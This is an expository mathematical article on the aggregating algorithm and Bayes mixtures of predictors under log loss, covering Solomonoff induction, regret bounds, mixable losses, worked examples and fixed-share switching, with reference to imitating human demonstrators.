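# Mixing trained predictors with the aggregating algorithm: logarithmic loss guarantees and what they mean for imitating people

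## Log loss, pools of predictors and the guarantee to be recovered

The aggregating algorithm, which the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk developed around 1990, combines several probabilistic predictors into one. At each step, it gives more weight to the predictors that have done well so far. Under logarithmic loss, a standard way of scoring probabilistic predictions, its total loss exceeds that of the best of N predictors by at most log N, whatever the data.

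A language model is a probabilistic predictor, so the method applies to language models directly. It is also relevant to imitation, because an engineer can train a predictor on what a person has written or done, let it act by sampling from its predictions, and then seek a proof that it behaves roughly as the person would. Researchers measure such proofs against an ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964, which has a very strong guarantee but which no computer can run.

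### Predictors and log loss

A *sequential predictor* is a rule that takes the symbols seen so far and gives a probability to each possible next symbol. For a language model, the symbols are *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose someone ends an email with "See you Tuesday", and a language model gives probability 0.5 to "See", 0.8 to "you" and 0.25 to "Tuesday".

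The *log loss* of a prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually came next. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The three losses here are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39 nats, which add up to 2.30. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.1, the model's probability for the whole phrase, and −ln 0.1 is also 2.30. The two figures always agree, because logarithms turn products into sums:

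$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} -\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;=\; -\ln \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;=\; -\ln p(x_{1:n}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before step t and $x_{1:n}$ for the whole sequence. Most of the proofs in this subject need little more than this identity.

Log loss has no upper limit. A predictor that gave probability 0.001 to what happened loses 6.9 nats at that step, and a predictor that gave it zero loses infinitely much. To keep its total loss low, a predictor has to give some probability to everything that might occur.

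Total log loss, converted to bits, is also approximately the length of the file that a predictor can compress the sequence into. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a worked example of *arithmetic coding*, which turns any sequential predictor into a file compressor. The method starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the piece belonging to the symbol that occurred, and repeats with the next symbol. In the paper's example, encoding the string "AIXI" narrows the interval to [0, 0.45) after the A and to [0.09, 0.36) after the first I, and seven binary digits are enough to identify the final interval. The width p of the final interval equals the probability of the whole string, and identifying it takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is the total log loss, plus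 a bit or two of overhead for the entire file.

The language model Chinchilla 70B, whose training data were mainly text, compressed speech recordings to 16.4% of their raw size in this way, against 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. But *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026) notes that the receiver can decode the file only by running the same model as the sender, with the same tokenizer and settings. In the tests by Delétang and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 shrank a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but counting the model as part of the message brought the total to about fourteen times the original gigabyte. Solomonoff's bound also includes a term for the length of the predictor's description.

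### Three ways to compare

A total loss means little on its own, because some sequences are hard for every predictor. *Regret* is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of some other predictor on the same sequence. If a second model had given "See you Tuesday" a probability of 0.2, its loss would be 1.61 nats, and the first model's regret relative to it would be 2.30 − 1.61 = 0.69, which is ln 2. By the identity above, regret under log loss is the logarithm of the other predictor's probability for the sequence divided by the learner's. The definition doesn't involve a true distribution, so regret makes sense even if the data come from an adversary or from no random process at all.

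The other two measures do need a true distribution. Take a person who says yes to a certain kind of request with probability 0.9, and a model that predicts yes with probability 0.6. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, here 0.3. The *KL divergence* is the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when the data come from the other:

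$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{person} \,\|\, \text{model}) = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.226 \text{ nats}.$$

The model loses 0.551 nats per answer on average. A predictor that knew the person's exact probabilities would still lose 0.325, because the person is partly random. This minimum expected loss is the *entropy*, and the model's excess loss is the KL divergence. Nobody knows the entropy of a real person's behaviour, so a low log loss alone doesn't show how close an imitator is. But as *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* (2026) points out for robots that learn from an expert, the entropy cancels when we compare two imitators of the same expert, so the difference in their expected losses equals the difference in their KL divergences.

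Total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence (Pinsker's inequality). In this example the bound is 0.336, and the true total variation is 0.3.

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the direction matters a great deal for imitation. Suppose a person never takes a certain action and an imitator takes it 1% of the time. Then KL(person ‖ imitator) is only about 0.01 nats, while KL(imitator ‖ person) is infinite. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, stress that a Bayesian imitator can be counted on to make only KL(person ‖ imitator) small. A person's behaviour gives much weaker evidence about what they would never do than about what they do.

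### Imitation as prediction

The person is the *demonstrator*, and the system that acts by sampling from a prediction of the person is the *imitator*. To build an imitator, one trains a predictor to give high probability to what the demonstrator wrote or did, then samples actions from its predictions and carries them out. Roboticists call the training step behaviour cloning. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), probabilistic behaviour cloning minimises the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions, which is the same as log loss. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that next-token prediction, the task language models are trained on, can also count as imitation learning. The demonstrators are then the people who wrote the training text.

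Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) gave the problem a very general form in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. One of their examples is a sales representative at a software company who deals with clients by email. A relationship with a client cannot be reset, so the imitator faces one long history of actions and observations and cannot practise on repeated copies of the same episode. The demonstrator is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions given the history so far, and the only assumption is that this rule belongs to a known countable set of candidates. The problem is *realizable* when this assumption holds and *misspecified* when the demonstrator's true distribution lies outside the set.

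When an imitator samples its actions from its predictions, those actions affect what it observes next, whereas a weather forecast does not affect the weather. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot whose slightly misaligned grasp leads to observations that no demonstration contained, where it may perform much worse. Low loss on the demonstrator's histories therefore does not guarantee good behaviour on the histories the imitator produces.

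### Solomonoff's mixture

Suppose there is a set of predictors, the *pool*, and call each member a *component*. Give component i a prior weight $w_i > 0$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The *Bayes mixture* is the weighted average of the probabilities that the components give to whole sequences:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\, \mu_i(x) \;\ge\; w_i\, \mu_i(x).$$

The inequality on the right is called *dominance*. It holds because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's regret relative to component i is at most $-\ln w_i$, on every sequence and at every length (Sterkenburg 2026, *Solomonoff induction*).

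Solomonoff's idea was to put every computable predictor into the pool. If q is a predictor and $\ell(q)$ is the length in bits of a program that computes it, then q gets prior weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so short programs start with more weight. (The programming language has to be one in which no valid program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights at or below 1.) Writing S for the resulting mixture,

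$$S(x) \ge 2^{-\ell(q)}\, q(x), \qquad\text{hence}\qquad -\log_2 S(x) \le -\log_2 q(x) + \ell(q).$$

The second formula can be understood in terms of compression. One way to send a file is to send the program for q, which takes $\ell(q)$ bits, and then the file compressed with q. Solomonoff's mixture does at least as well as this for every q, without anyone having to know which q is good. If a predictor has a 1,000-bit program, its total log loss can be at most 693 nats lower than the mixture's. Over a million tokens, that is less than a thousandth of a nat per token.

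If the data really do come from a computable source μ, this turns into a statement about accuracy. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, lay out the steps. Put μ in the place of q, average over the sequences that μ generates, and split the logarithm of the ratio into one term per step. Each term is an expected KL divergence, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, S(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\big] \le \ell(\mu)\ln 2 .$$

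The right-hand side does not contain n, so the total expected error over an infinite future is finite, and the error per step must shrink towards zero. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the bound is again 693 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, each step at which the prediction is off by more than 0.1 in total variation adds more than 0.02 nats to the total, so the expected number of such steps is below 34,700, however long the sequence runs. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff's own first version of the error bound came fourteen years after the predictor. In that version, which Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) restate in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, the expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities have a finite sum.

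Applied to a person, this would be a very strong guarantee. It requires only that a finite program can compute the person's behaviour, as a probability distribution over actions given histories. Nobody has to find the program or make assumptions about psychology. The constant could still be enormous. It also depends on the programming language, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) repeats the known warning that a bad enough choice of universal machine makes the error bound arbitrarily large.

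### Why nobody can run it

A short argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no computable predictor can have a finite regret bound relative to every computable predictor. Sterkenburg gives a simple version for sequences of zeros and ones. Suppose some computable predictor had such a bound. We can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down a bit to which it gives probability at most one half. The predictor loses at least ln 2 nats at every step, so its total loss grows without bound. The sequence is computable because this procedure computes it, so another computable predictor can follow the procedure, give probability 1 to each bit and lose nothing. The first predictor's regret relative to the second is therefore infinite, which contradicts the supposition. Solomonoff's mixture has the regret bound, so it cannot be computable.

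Leonid Levin found a partial repair by enlarging the pool to include programs that may at some point stop producing output. A computer can approximate the probabilities that the resulting mixture assigns to whole sequences from below, ever more closely. A prediction of the next symbol is a ratio of two such probabilities, and a computer cannot approximate this ratio from below in the same way. It can still produce estimates that converge to the right prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare functions of this kind to an algorithm that one can stop at any time for a preliminary answer. But one cannot know how far off that answer is.

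Rathmanner and Hutter are untroubled by this. They treat the mixture as a gold standard, much as perfect play by exhaustive search is a standard for chess programs that search only a few moves ahead. Sterkenburg is sceptical, and is more convincing about guarantees. Any computable approximation loses the universal guarantee, which was the reason for wanting the mixture. Worse, for any prediction method, one can choose a universal machine and a cutoff under which that method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's, so calling a method an approximation does not by itself guarantee anything about how well it predicts.

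Restricting the pool to fast programs makes the method computable, but Goldberg and colleagues explain that an efficient general method of this kind would imply that one-way functions, which modern cryptography depends on, do not exist. They add that the theory does not yet give guarantees for concrete large language models.

A much cruder restriction is to use a short list of already trained models. Each model can be computed, so their weighted average can be too, and dominance holds for any pool, including a pool of eight. With N models, the extra log loss from not knowing the best one in advance is at most log N nats. However, the mixture is no longer guaranteed to match every computable predictor, and no one would expect eight trained models to include a particular person's exact distribution. Does a mixture over a finite list of trained models keep a usable version of Solomonoff's inequality,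 and is that version enough for imitating a person?

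## The aggregating algorithm and the proof of the log N bound

A mixture over a finite list of models keeps a usable version of Solomonoff's inequality. For N equally weighted models the constant is ln N, which is only 2.08 nats for eight models and 6.91 for a thousand. Vovk reached this bound through the more general question of how a learner should combine predictors under any given loss function. His answer also shows which loss functions allow a constant bound.

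### The game

Vovk (1999), in *Derandomizing Stochastic Prediction Strategies*, describes prediction as a game played in rounds. In each round, every component makes a prediction, the learner sees these predictions and makes its own, and then the outcome appears. The learner and each component incur a loss λ(p, x), where p is the prediction made and x is the outcome. The learner tries to keep its total loss close to that of the component with the smallest total loss, without knowing in advance which component that will be.

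The outcomes in the game can come from any source. Kalnishkan (2002), in *The Aggregating Algorithm and Predictive Complexity*, even allows the components' predictions and the outcomes to be chosen jointly to the learner's disadvantage. The components may also be uncomputable or use information that the learner never sees. The learner needs only their predictions, so a trained language model can serve as a component even if nobody understands how it works.

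A learner that always copies the component with the lowest loss so far can have regret that grows without limit. Suppose that one component always gives probability 0.9 to the symbol 1 and another always gives it 0.1. If each new symbol is the one to which the current leader gives probability 0.1, the learner loses 2.30 nats per step. Each component gives probability 0.9 to about half of the symbols, so the better one loses about 1.20 nats per step on average, and the learner's regret grows by 1.1 nats per step. A Bayes mixture of the same two components never has total regret above ln 2 = 0.69 nats.

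### The algorithm

The aggregating algorithm keeps a weight for each component and has a *learning rate* η > 0, which sets how sharply the weights respond to losses. After each outcome $x_t$, the algorithm multiplies the weight of component i by $e^{-\eta\lambda(p_{i,t},\,x_t)}$ and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1.

To make its next prediction, the algorithm computes a number for every outcome x that might occur:

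$$g_t(x) = -\frac{1}{\eta}\ln \sum_i w_{i,t-1}\, e^{-\eta\lambda(p_{i,t},\,x)} .$$

This list of numbers is the *generalized prediction*. Each number is a kind of average of the components' losses on one outcome, with smaller losses counting for more. The list may not match the losses of any permitted prediction, so in the last step, called *substitution*, the algorithm looks for a permitted prediction whose loss is at most $g_t(x)$ for every x.

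A small example shows why this step matters. Two equally weighted components forecast rain with probabilities 0.5 and 0.9. The loss is the squared error $(p-x)^2$, where x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and η is 2. If it rains, the components lose 0.25 and 0.01, and the generalized prediction is 0.116. If it stays dry, they lose 0.25 and 0.81, and the generalized prediction is 0.455. The learner needs a single probability whose loss is no greater than the generalized prediction in either case. A forecast of 0.67 works, with losses of 0.109 if it rains and 0.449 if it stays dry. The plain average of 0.7 would lose 0.49 on a dry day, which exceeds the limit of 0.455.

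A loss function is *η-mixable* if the substitution succeeds for every choice of weights and predictions, and *mixable* if it is η-mixable for some η > 0.

For a mixable loss, the proof of the regret bound takes a few lines. Chernov, Kalnishkan and colleagues, in *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice*, build theirs on a weighted sum that cannot grow from one round to the next. The version here tracks the total weight instead. Leave the weights unscaled, so that after n rounds component i has weight $w_i e^{-\eta L_i}$, where $w_i$ is its prior weight and $L_i$ its total loss. In each round, the value $g_t(x_t)$ is $-1/\eta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which the total weight shrinks. These factors multiply, so

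$$L_{\text{learner}} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{n} g_t(x_t) \;=\; -\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\sum_j w_j e^{-\eta L_j} \;\le\; L_i + \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

The first inequality is the substitution step, applied n times. The last one keeps only component i's term in the sum. With equal prior weights, the regret is at most (ln N)/η.

Conversely, Chernov and Vovk (2009) state in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* that if a loss is not η-mixable, no strategy can guarantee regret of at most (ln N)/η. η-mixability is therefore necessary and sufficient for this bound, and the largest η for which the loss is mixable gives the best constant.

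### Log loss gives the Bayes mixture

Under log loss, $\lambda(p, x) = -\ln p(x)$. With η = 1, the factor $e^{-\lambda(p_i,\,x)}$ is simply the probability $p_i(x)$, and the generalized prediction becomes

$$g_t(x) = -\ln \sum_i w_{i,t-1}\, p_i(x \mid x_{<t}).$$

This is the log loss of the weighted average of the components' probabilities. That average is itself a probability distribution, so the learner can announce it directly, and the condition for substitution holds with equality. The weight update becomes Bayes' rule, which multiplies each component's weight by the probability that component gave to the observed symbol and then rescales the weights. Cabrera Pacheco, Derr and Williamson (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Loss Aggregation and an Adapted Aggregating Algorithm*, derive the same reduction and treat it as worth preserving when they extend the algorithm to other ways of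 adding up losses.

A larger η would give a smaller constant, but η can't exceed 1 for log loss. If one of two equally weighted components is certain of 0 and the other is certain of 1, the generalized prediction is (ln 2)/η for both outcomes. When η is above 1, a prediction whose loss stays within that limit would have to give each outcome a probability above one half, which is impossible because the two probabilities sum to 1.

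The Bayesian case is older than the general algorithm. Statisticians were averaging likelihoods by 1970, and *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (Kirschner, Krause and colleagues, 2025) traces that work to Abraham Wald and Herbert Robbins. Solomonoff's 1964 mixture uses the same average over an infinite pool. DeSantis, Markowsky and Wegman published a Bayesian scheme for merging predictors in 1988, and Littlestone and Warmuth developed the Weighted Majority Algorithm, which combines yes-or-no predictions by a weighted vote. Vovk's papers of 1990 and 1998 gave a general rule that included these methods as special cases. Thomas Cover's universal portfolio, a method for dividing money among stocks, is another special case, though Cover developed it independently.

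Machine-learning researchers often know the same idea through *Hedge*, a later algorithm that also multiplies weights by exponentials of losses. Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025), in *Bayesian Ensembling*, credit Vovk with observing that updating a Bayesian average of models online is Hedge with one particular learning rate. So we can use Bayes' rule purely to keep regret low, without believing that one of the models is true.

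### Losses that are mixable and losses that are not

Square loss for binary outcomes is 2-mixable, as Chernov and Vovk note, so the regret is at most ½ ln N. The right prediction for this loss is not the plain weighted average, as the rain example showed.

Absolute loss, |p − x|, is not mixable, even though it looks similar. With η = 1 and two equally weighted components again, one giving rain probability 1 and the other probability 0, the generalized prediction is 0.38 for both outcomes. A forecast p loses 1 − p if it rains and p if it doesn't, so its loss is at least 0.5 in one of the two cases, which is more than 0.38. A smaller η narrows this gap, but the gap stays positive for every η > 0.

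The aggregating algorithm still works after a fashion. Kalnishkan calculates the smallest factor c by which one must multiply the generalized prediction so that a permitted prediction always fits under it:

$$c = \frac{\eta}{2\ln\frac{2}{1+e^{-\eta}}} \approx 1 + \frac{\eta}{4} \quad\text{for small } \eta.$$

The guarantee becomes $L_{\text{learner}} \le c\,L_i + (c/\eta)\ln N$. A smaller $\eta$ lowers $c$, which reduces the first term but increases the second. Over $T$ rounds, no component can lose more than $T$, so the regret is at most about $\eta T/4 + (\ln N)/\eta$. Setting $\eta = 2\sqrt{(\ln N)/T}$ makes these two terms equal and gives a bound of about $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. With four components and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 118, compared with 0.69 for square loss.

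No algorithm can avoid growth of this order. Suppose one component always says 0, another always says 1, and fair coin tosses decide the outcomes. Every learner then has an expected loss of T/2 over T tosses. The better of the two components has an expected loss about $\sqrt{T/(2\pi)}$ lower, or 40 lower over 10,000 tosses, because heads and tails rarely come out exactly equal. Every learner therefore has at least that much regret on some sequence.

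Counting mistakes is even worse if the learner must answer 0 or 1 and cannot randomise. The next outcome can always be the opposite of its answer, so the learner can be wrong in every round, while one of the same two components is wrong in at most half of them. In this game the aggregating algorithm becomes the Weighted Majority Algorithm. Vovk gives an example with three rounds and three components, in which the learner makes two mistakes and the two best components make one each.

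Log loss is one of the favourable cases, even though the loss on a single prediction can be infinite. Whether a loss function is favourable depends on its shape, and in particular on whether a learner can hedge between two conflicting predictions without incurring too much loss.

### The proof for log loss, with money

Under log loss, a learner that predicts with posterior weights assigns the next symbol probability $\xi(x_{1:t})/\xi(x_{<t})$, where ξ is the Bayes mixture over whole sequences. Multiplying these ratios gives $\xi(x_{1:n})$, so the learner's total loss is $-\ln \xi(x_{1:n})$. With equal prior weights, the dominance inequality guarantees that $\xi(x_{1:n})$ is at least 1/N of each component's probability for the sequence, so the regret is at most ln N.

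Kalnishkan explains log loss as a form of gambling. A gambler starts with £1. Before each symbol, the gambler divides the money among the possible symbols in proportion to a predictor's probabilities, then keeps only the money placed on the symbol that occurs. At the end of the sequence, the gambler has $p(x_{1:n})$ pounds. The predictor's log loss is minus the logarithm of this amount.

To run the mixture, the gambler splits the £1 into N equal pots and bets each pot according to a different component. The probability the learner gives each symbol is the share of the remaining money bet on it. At the end the gambler has at least what is in the best pot. That pot started with 1/N of the pound, so it holds 1/N of what the best component would have kept from a full pound. Taking logarithms turns the factor of 1/N into the additive ln N in the bound.

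Like Solomonoff's bound, this bound can also be interpreted in terms of compression, with the $\log_2 N$ bits needed to identify a component replacing the length of a program.

### The exact regret

The dominance proof throws away the contents of every pot but one. Keeping them gives an equation instead of an inequality. The posterior weight of component i is the share of the remaining money in its pot, $w_i\,p_i(x_{1:n})/\xi(x_{1:n})$. Dividing by the prior weight and taking logarithms gives

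$$\ln\frac{\text{posterior weight of } i}{\text{prior weight of } i} \;=\; \ln\frac{p_i(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})} \;=\; L_{\text{mixture}} - L_i .$$

The right-hand side is the regret relative to component i. A posterior weight cannot exceed 1, so with equal priors the regret cannot exceed ln N.

The equation also shows that the regret approaches its upper bound of ln N when one component's cumulative loss is so much lower than the others' that it has nearly all the posterior weight. If k components tie for the lowest loss, each has a posterior weight of at most 1/k, so the regret relative to each is at most ln(N/k). For example, suppose a pool contains ten copies of one model and a single different model. The regret is at most ln(11/10), or about 0.1 nats, if the copied model is the best, but it can approach ln 11, or about 2.4 nats, if the different model is the best.

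A Bayes mixture protects the learner against picking the wrong model, but its total log loss over the whole sequence can never be lower than that of its best component. The posterior weights and the prior weights both add up to 1, so some component must have a posterior weight at least as large as its prior weight. The mixture's regret relative to that component is zero or more.

In the realizable case, where the data come from one of the components, the same ratio gives a probabilistic guarantee. Kirschner and colleagues use Ville's inequality to show that there is at most a δ chance that the mixture's probability for the data ever reaches 1/δ times the true component's. Equivalently, the true component's posterior weight has at most a δ chance of ever falling to δ times its prior weight. With ten equally weighted components, the true component's weight has at most a 1% chance of ever falling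 from 0.1 to 0.001.

### A worked example with three components

Components A, B and C each start with a weight of one third. The table shows the probabilities they assigned to the four symbols that occurred, and the mixture's results.

| Step | Probability from A, B, C | Weight of A, B, C before the step | Mixture's probability | Mixture's loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.63 |
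| 2 | 0.5, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.313, 0.563, 0.125 | 0.688 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.227, 0.736, 0.036 | 0.216 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.525, 0.340, 0.134 | 0.596 | 0.52 |
| End | | 0.441, 0.514, 0.045 | | 3.05 in total |

B made confident predictions and was right three times out of four, for a total loss of 2.62 nats. A gave even odds every time and lost 2.77, and C lost 5.05. The mixture's regret relative to B is 3.05 − 2.62 = 0.43, well below the bound of ln 3 = 1.10. We can also compute this regret from B's final and initial weights, as ln(0.514/0.333) = 0.43. The regret relative to C is ln(0.045/0.333), about −2.00, so the mixture's loss was about two nats lower than C's.

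The mixture's loss was largest at the third step, because B had 74% of the weight by then and gave the symbol that occurred a probability of only 0.1. The mixture still did better than B at that step because A and C had some weight. Afterwards A had the most weight, but B narrowly overtook it after the fourth step. The regret is far below the log N bound because A still has 44% of the weight. If the same four-step pattern occurred twenty times in a row, B's weight would rise to 0.956 and the regret to 1.05.

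In a pool of clearly different language models, one will usually have a much lower total loss than the others over a long text, and the regret will then settle close to its upper bound of ln N. We should therefore expect regret near the bound on long texts in general, not only in contrived cases. It is still small because it stops growing as the text gets longer.

### Why no method can do better

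No method, whether or not it is a Bayes mixture, can guarantee less than ln N. The proof needs only a pool of components that each assign probability one to a different fixed sequence of outcomes.

Suppose there are N different sequences of the same length, and component i gives probability 1 to every symbol of sequence i. Any learner's probabilities for the N sequences add up to at most 1, so the learner must give at least one of them a probability of 1/N or less. If that sequence occurs, the learner's loss is at least ln N. The component that gave it probability 1 has zero loss, so the regret is at least ln N.

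The sequences can be short. Eight components can cover all eight sequences of three binary symbols, with each component assigning probability one to a different sequence. An equally weighted mixture then predicts each symbol with probability one half, so its loss is ln 2 per symbol and exactly ln 8 in total. Each symbol eliminates half of the remaining components, so only the correct one is left after three symbols.

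Vovk (1998) proved a much more general optimality result, which Kalnishkan restates. If some method guarantees a loss of at most $c\,L_i + a\ln N$ for every pool size and every sequence, then the aggregating algorithm achieves constants at least as good, with a suitable learning rate or in the limit of such rates. So for log loss, nobody can improve the guarantee without changing the problem, for instance by making assumptions about the data or the components.

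### Four bookmakers and ten thousand tennis matches

Chernov (2010), in *Multiobjective Prediction with Expert Advice*, tested the log-loss version on tennis betting odds, with four bookmakers (Bet365, Centrebet, Expekt and Pinnacle Sports) as the components. Vovk and Zhdanov (2007) had collected the odds for *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, covering 10,087 matches played between 2004 and 2007.

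Bookmakers' odds have to be converted into probabilities. If a bookmaker pays 1.50 for each unit staked on one player and 2.60 on the other, the inverses are 0.667 and 0.385, which add up to 1.05. The excess over 1 is the bookmaker's margin. Vovk and Zhdanov divide each inverse by the sum to get forecasts of 0.634 and 0.366.

With four bookmakers, the mixture's total loss can exceed the best bookmaker's by at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, which is about 0.00014 nats per match. Chernov plots each bookmaker's total loss minus the mixture's after every match, along with this bound. The theorem guarantees the bound, so the plot is more useful for showing scale. Its vertical axis extends to 25 nats, which suggests that the weakest bookmaker finished much further behind the mixture than the mixture could ever be behind the best.

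Vovk and Zhdanov's own experiment used square loss on the same matches. They describe the theoretical bound as "rather tight" for the tennis data, and the algorithm stayed close to the best bookmaker even though some of the others did poorly. In practice, several matches take place at once, so the learner cannot always update its weights between them. The plots looked the same when they held the weights fixed during simultaneous matches. This is a fairly easy test, because professional bookmakers watch each other's prices and none of them is likely to be far wrong for long.

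Chernov also ran each algorithm while measuring its performance with the other loss function, in which case the guarantee no longer holds. In theory, a learner that uses the log-loss algorithm with only two components can indefinitely trail one of them in square loss by at least a tenth of a point per round.

A log-loss guarantee on arbitrary data does not automatically carry over to other measures of error. Suppose one component predicts every outcome with complete certainty and is right 90% of the time, while another always assigns probability one half. The confident component has the lower square loss, averaging 0.1 per round against 0.25. But its first mistake gives it infinite log loss, so the Bayes mixture permanently reduces its weight to zero. The mixture then predicts one half in every round, and its average square loss is 0.15 higher than the confident component's.

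When both log loss and square loss matter, Chernov and Vovk's remedy is *defensive forecasting*. Chernov and colleagues found that, in the ordinary setting with a single loss, it makes the same predictions as the aggregating algorithm, despite its quite different origin. But it can also handle several losses at once. With N components, a single set of predictions keeps the log-loss regret below ln(2N) and the square-loss regret below ½ ln(2N). For the four bookmakers, adding the square-loss guarantee raises the bound on log-loss regret only from 1.39 to 2.08 nats.

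## Which predictors a mixture can be guaranteed to match, and at what price

The log N bound compares the mixture with single components that were in the pool from the start. We might want the mixture to match harder targets, such as a model released halfway through the text, a sequence of models each used on the passages it predicts well, or a weighted average that predicts better than any model in it.

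The same dominance argument covers many of these cases. If a rival predictor is in the pool with prior weight w, the mixture's regret relative to it is at most ln(1/w). The rival can itself be a combination of other predictors. But the rivals' weights must add up to 1, so a larger class of rivals leaves less weight for each. A computer must also be able to calculate the average.

### Prior weights and groups of similar models

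Halving a component's prior weight adds only 0.69 nats to its bound, so the bound stays small even for large pools. With two million equally weighted language models, the bound is 14.5 nats, which is a predictor's loss on a single token it gave a probability of one in two million. Running two million models would still take a great deal of computation.

Many models in such a pool would be slight variants of one another. Like the ten identical copies in the earlier example, a group of variants with total prior weight W shares a bound of about ln(1/W). For 1,000 near-duplicates among the two million models, the bound is 7.6 nats instead of 14.5.

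The members need not be so similar. Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, restate a standard bound that holds for any set of weights u over the components:

$$L_{\text{mixture}} - \sum_i u_i L_i \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, w).$$

If u is spread evenly over the 1,000 members, the right-hand side is again ln 2,000, or 7.6 nats, and the comparison is now with the group's average loss.

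If every model gets equal weight, the family with the most copies gets the most weight, though the number of copies may have little to do with how well the family predicts. A designer can instead divide the weight equally among families and then equally among the members of each family. With 50 families, the mixture's total log loss is then at most ln 50 = 3.9 nats above that of a model that is the only one in its family. For a model in a family of 40,000, the bound is 3.9 + 10.6 = 14.5 nats, the same as in the equally weighted pool of two million.

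### Models that arrive later

A designer who expects new models can reserve prior weight for them, but must decide what an absent model predicts in the meantime. Chernov and Vovk treat it as predicting whatever the mixture predicts, which Mourtada and Maillard call the abstention trick. This is equivalent to averaging over only the models that are present.

Under log loss, a component that predicts exactly as the mixture does keeps its weight, so the weight w reserved for a new model is intact when that model arrives. Until then, the absent component's loss equals the mixture's, so any regret relative to it comes from later tokens and is at most ln(1/w). If a designer reserves 10% of the weight for a model that arrives after 500,000 tokens, the mixture's total loss from then on exceeds the new model's by at most 2.3 nats, however long the text continues. The reservation adds 0.1 nats to the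 bounds for the original components.

Mourtada and Maillard prove that the designer can choose each model's weight when it arrives, without knowing how many more will come. In the simplest version, the eleventh model enters with a weight of 1/11, and the weights of the other ten are multiplied by 10/11. The mixture's regret relative to any model, counted from that model's arrival, is at most ln M, where M is the number of models so far. If the pool grows to 100 models, the bound for the eleventh rises from 2.4 to 4.6 nats.

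Another of their weightings gives early models a bound that doesn't depend on how many models join later. For example, a model that arrives alone at token 1,000 has a bound of 9.6 nats at token 1,000,000. With equal weights the bound would be lower unless more than about 15,000 models had joined, so few designers would need this weighting.

None of these bounds cover the tokens that come before a model arrives. One could run a new language model over the earlier text to see how it would have done, but a low loss might only mean that the text was in the model's training data.

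The bound holds at every moment after a model arrives, so we can also add up bounds for successive models. Suppose someone starts with one model and switches to a better one as soon as it is released, doing this five times while 20 models appear. The mixture's total loss exceeds that person's by at most 6 ln 20, or about 18 nats. This works only for switches to a model that has just arrived, because an older model may have lost nearly all of its weight by the time it becomes useful again.

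### Switching between components

Suppose a document has 1,000 tokens of prose followed by a long program, and a pool has one model that is better at prose and another that is better at code. If the coding model's loss is 0.5 nats per token higher on the prose, its weight at the end of the prose is about $e^{-500}$. If its loss is then 0.5 nats per token lower on the program, it needs about 1,000 tokens of code to catch up. Until then, the Bayes mixture relies on the prose model to predict code. Its bound still holds because it compares the mixture with each model's loss on the whole document, and neither model is good at both parts.

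*Fixed share*, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published in 1998, adds one step to Bayes' rule. After each update, the algorithm takes a small fraction α of each component's weight and divides it equally among the other components. With ten components and α = 0.00001, no weight can fall much below one in a million. The coding model then has to make up only about 14 nats, which takes 28 tokens.

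Fixed share is also a Bayes mixture. Each of its components is a sequence that assigns one of the original components to each token, such as "the prose model for 1,000 tokens, then the coding model". Mourtada and Maillard credit Vovk with first recognising this in 1999. There are $N^n$ such sequences for n tokens, far too many to list. But if the prior is that the sequence starts with a random component and, at each token, switches to a randomly chosen different one with probability α, then averaging over all sequences requires only N weights, and the calculation reduces to the sharing rule.

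A sequence with m switches has prior weight $\frac1N\left(\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\right)^{m}(1-\alpha)^{n-1-m}$. As always, the regret is at most minus the logarithm of the prior weight:

$$\ln N \;+\; m\ln\frac{N-1}{\alpha} \;+\; (n-1-m)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

For ten components, ten switches and a million tokens, the best choice is α = 0.00001. The three terms are then 2.3, 137.1 and 10.0 nats, about 149 in total. In *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently*, Koolen and de Rooij (2008) write the same bound in terms of an entropy.

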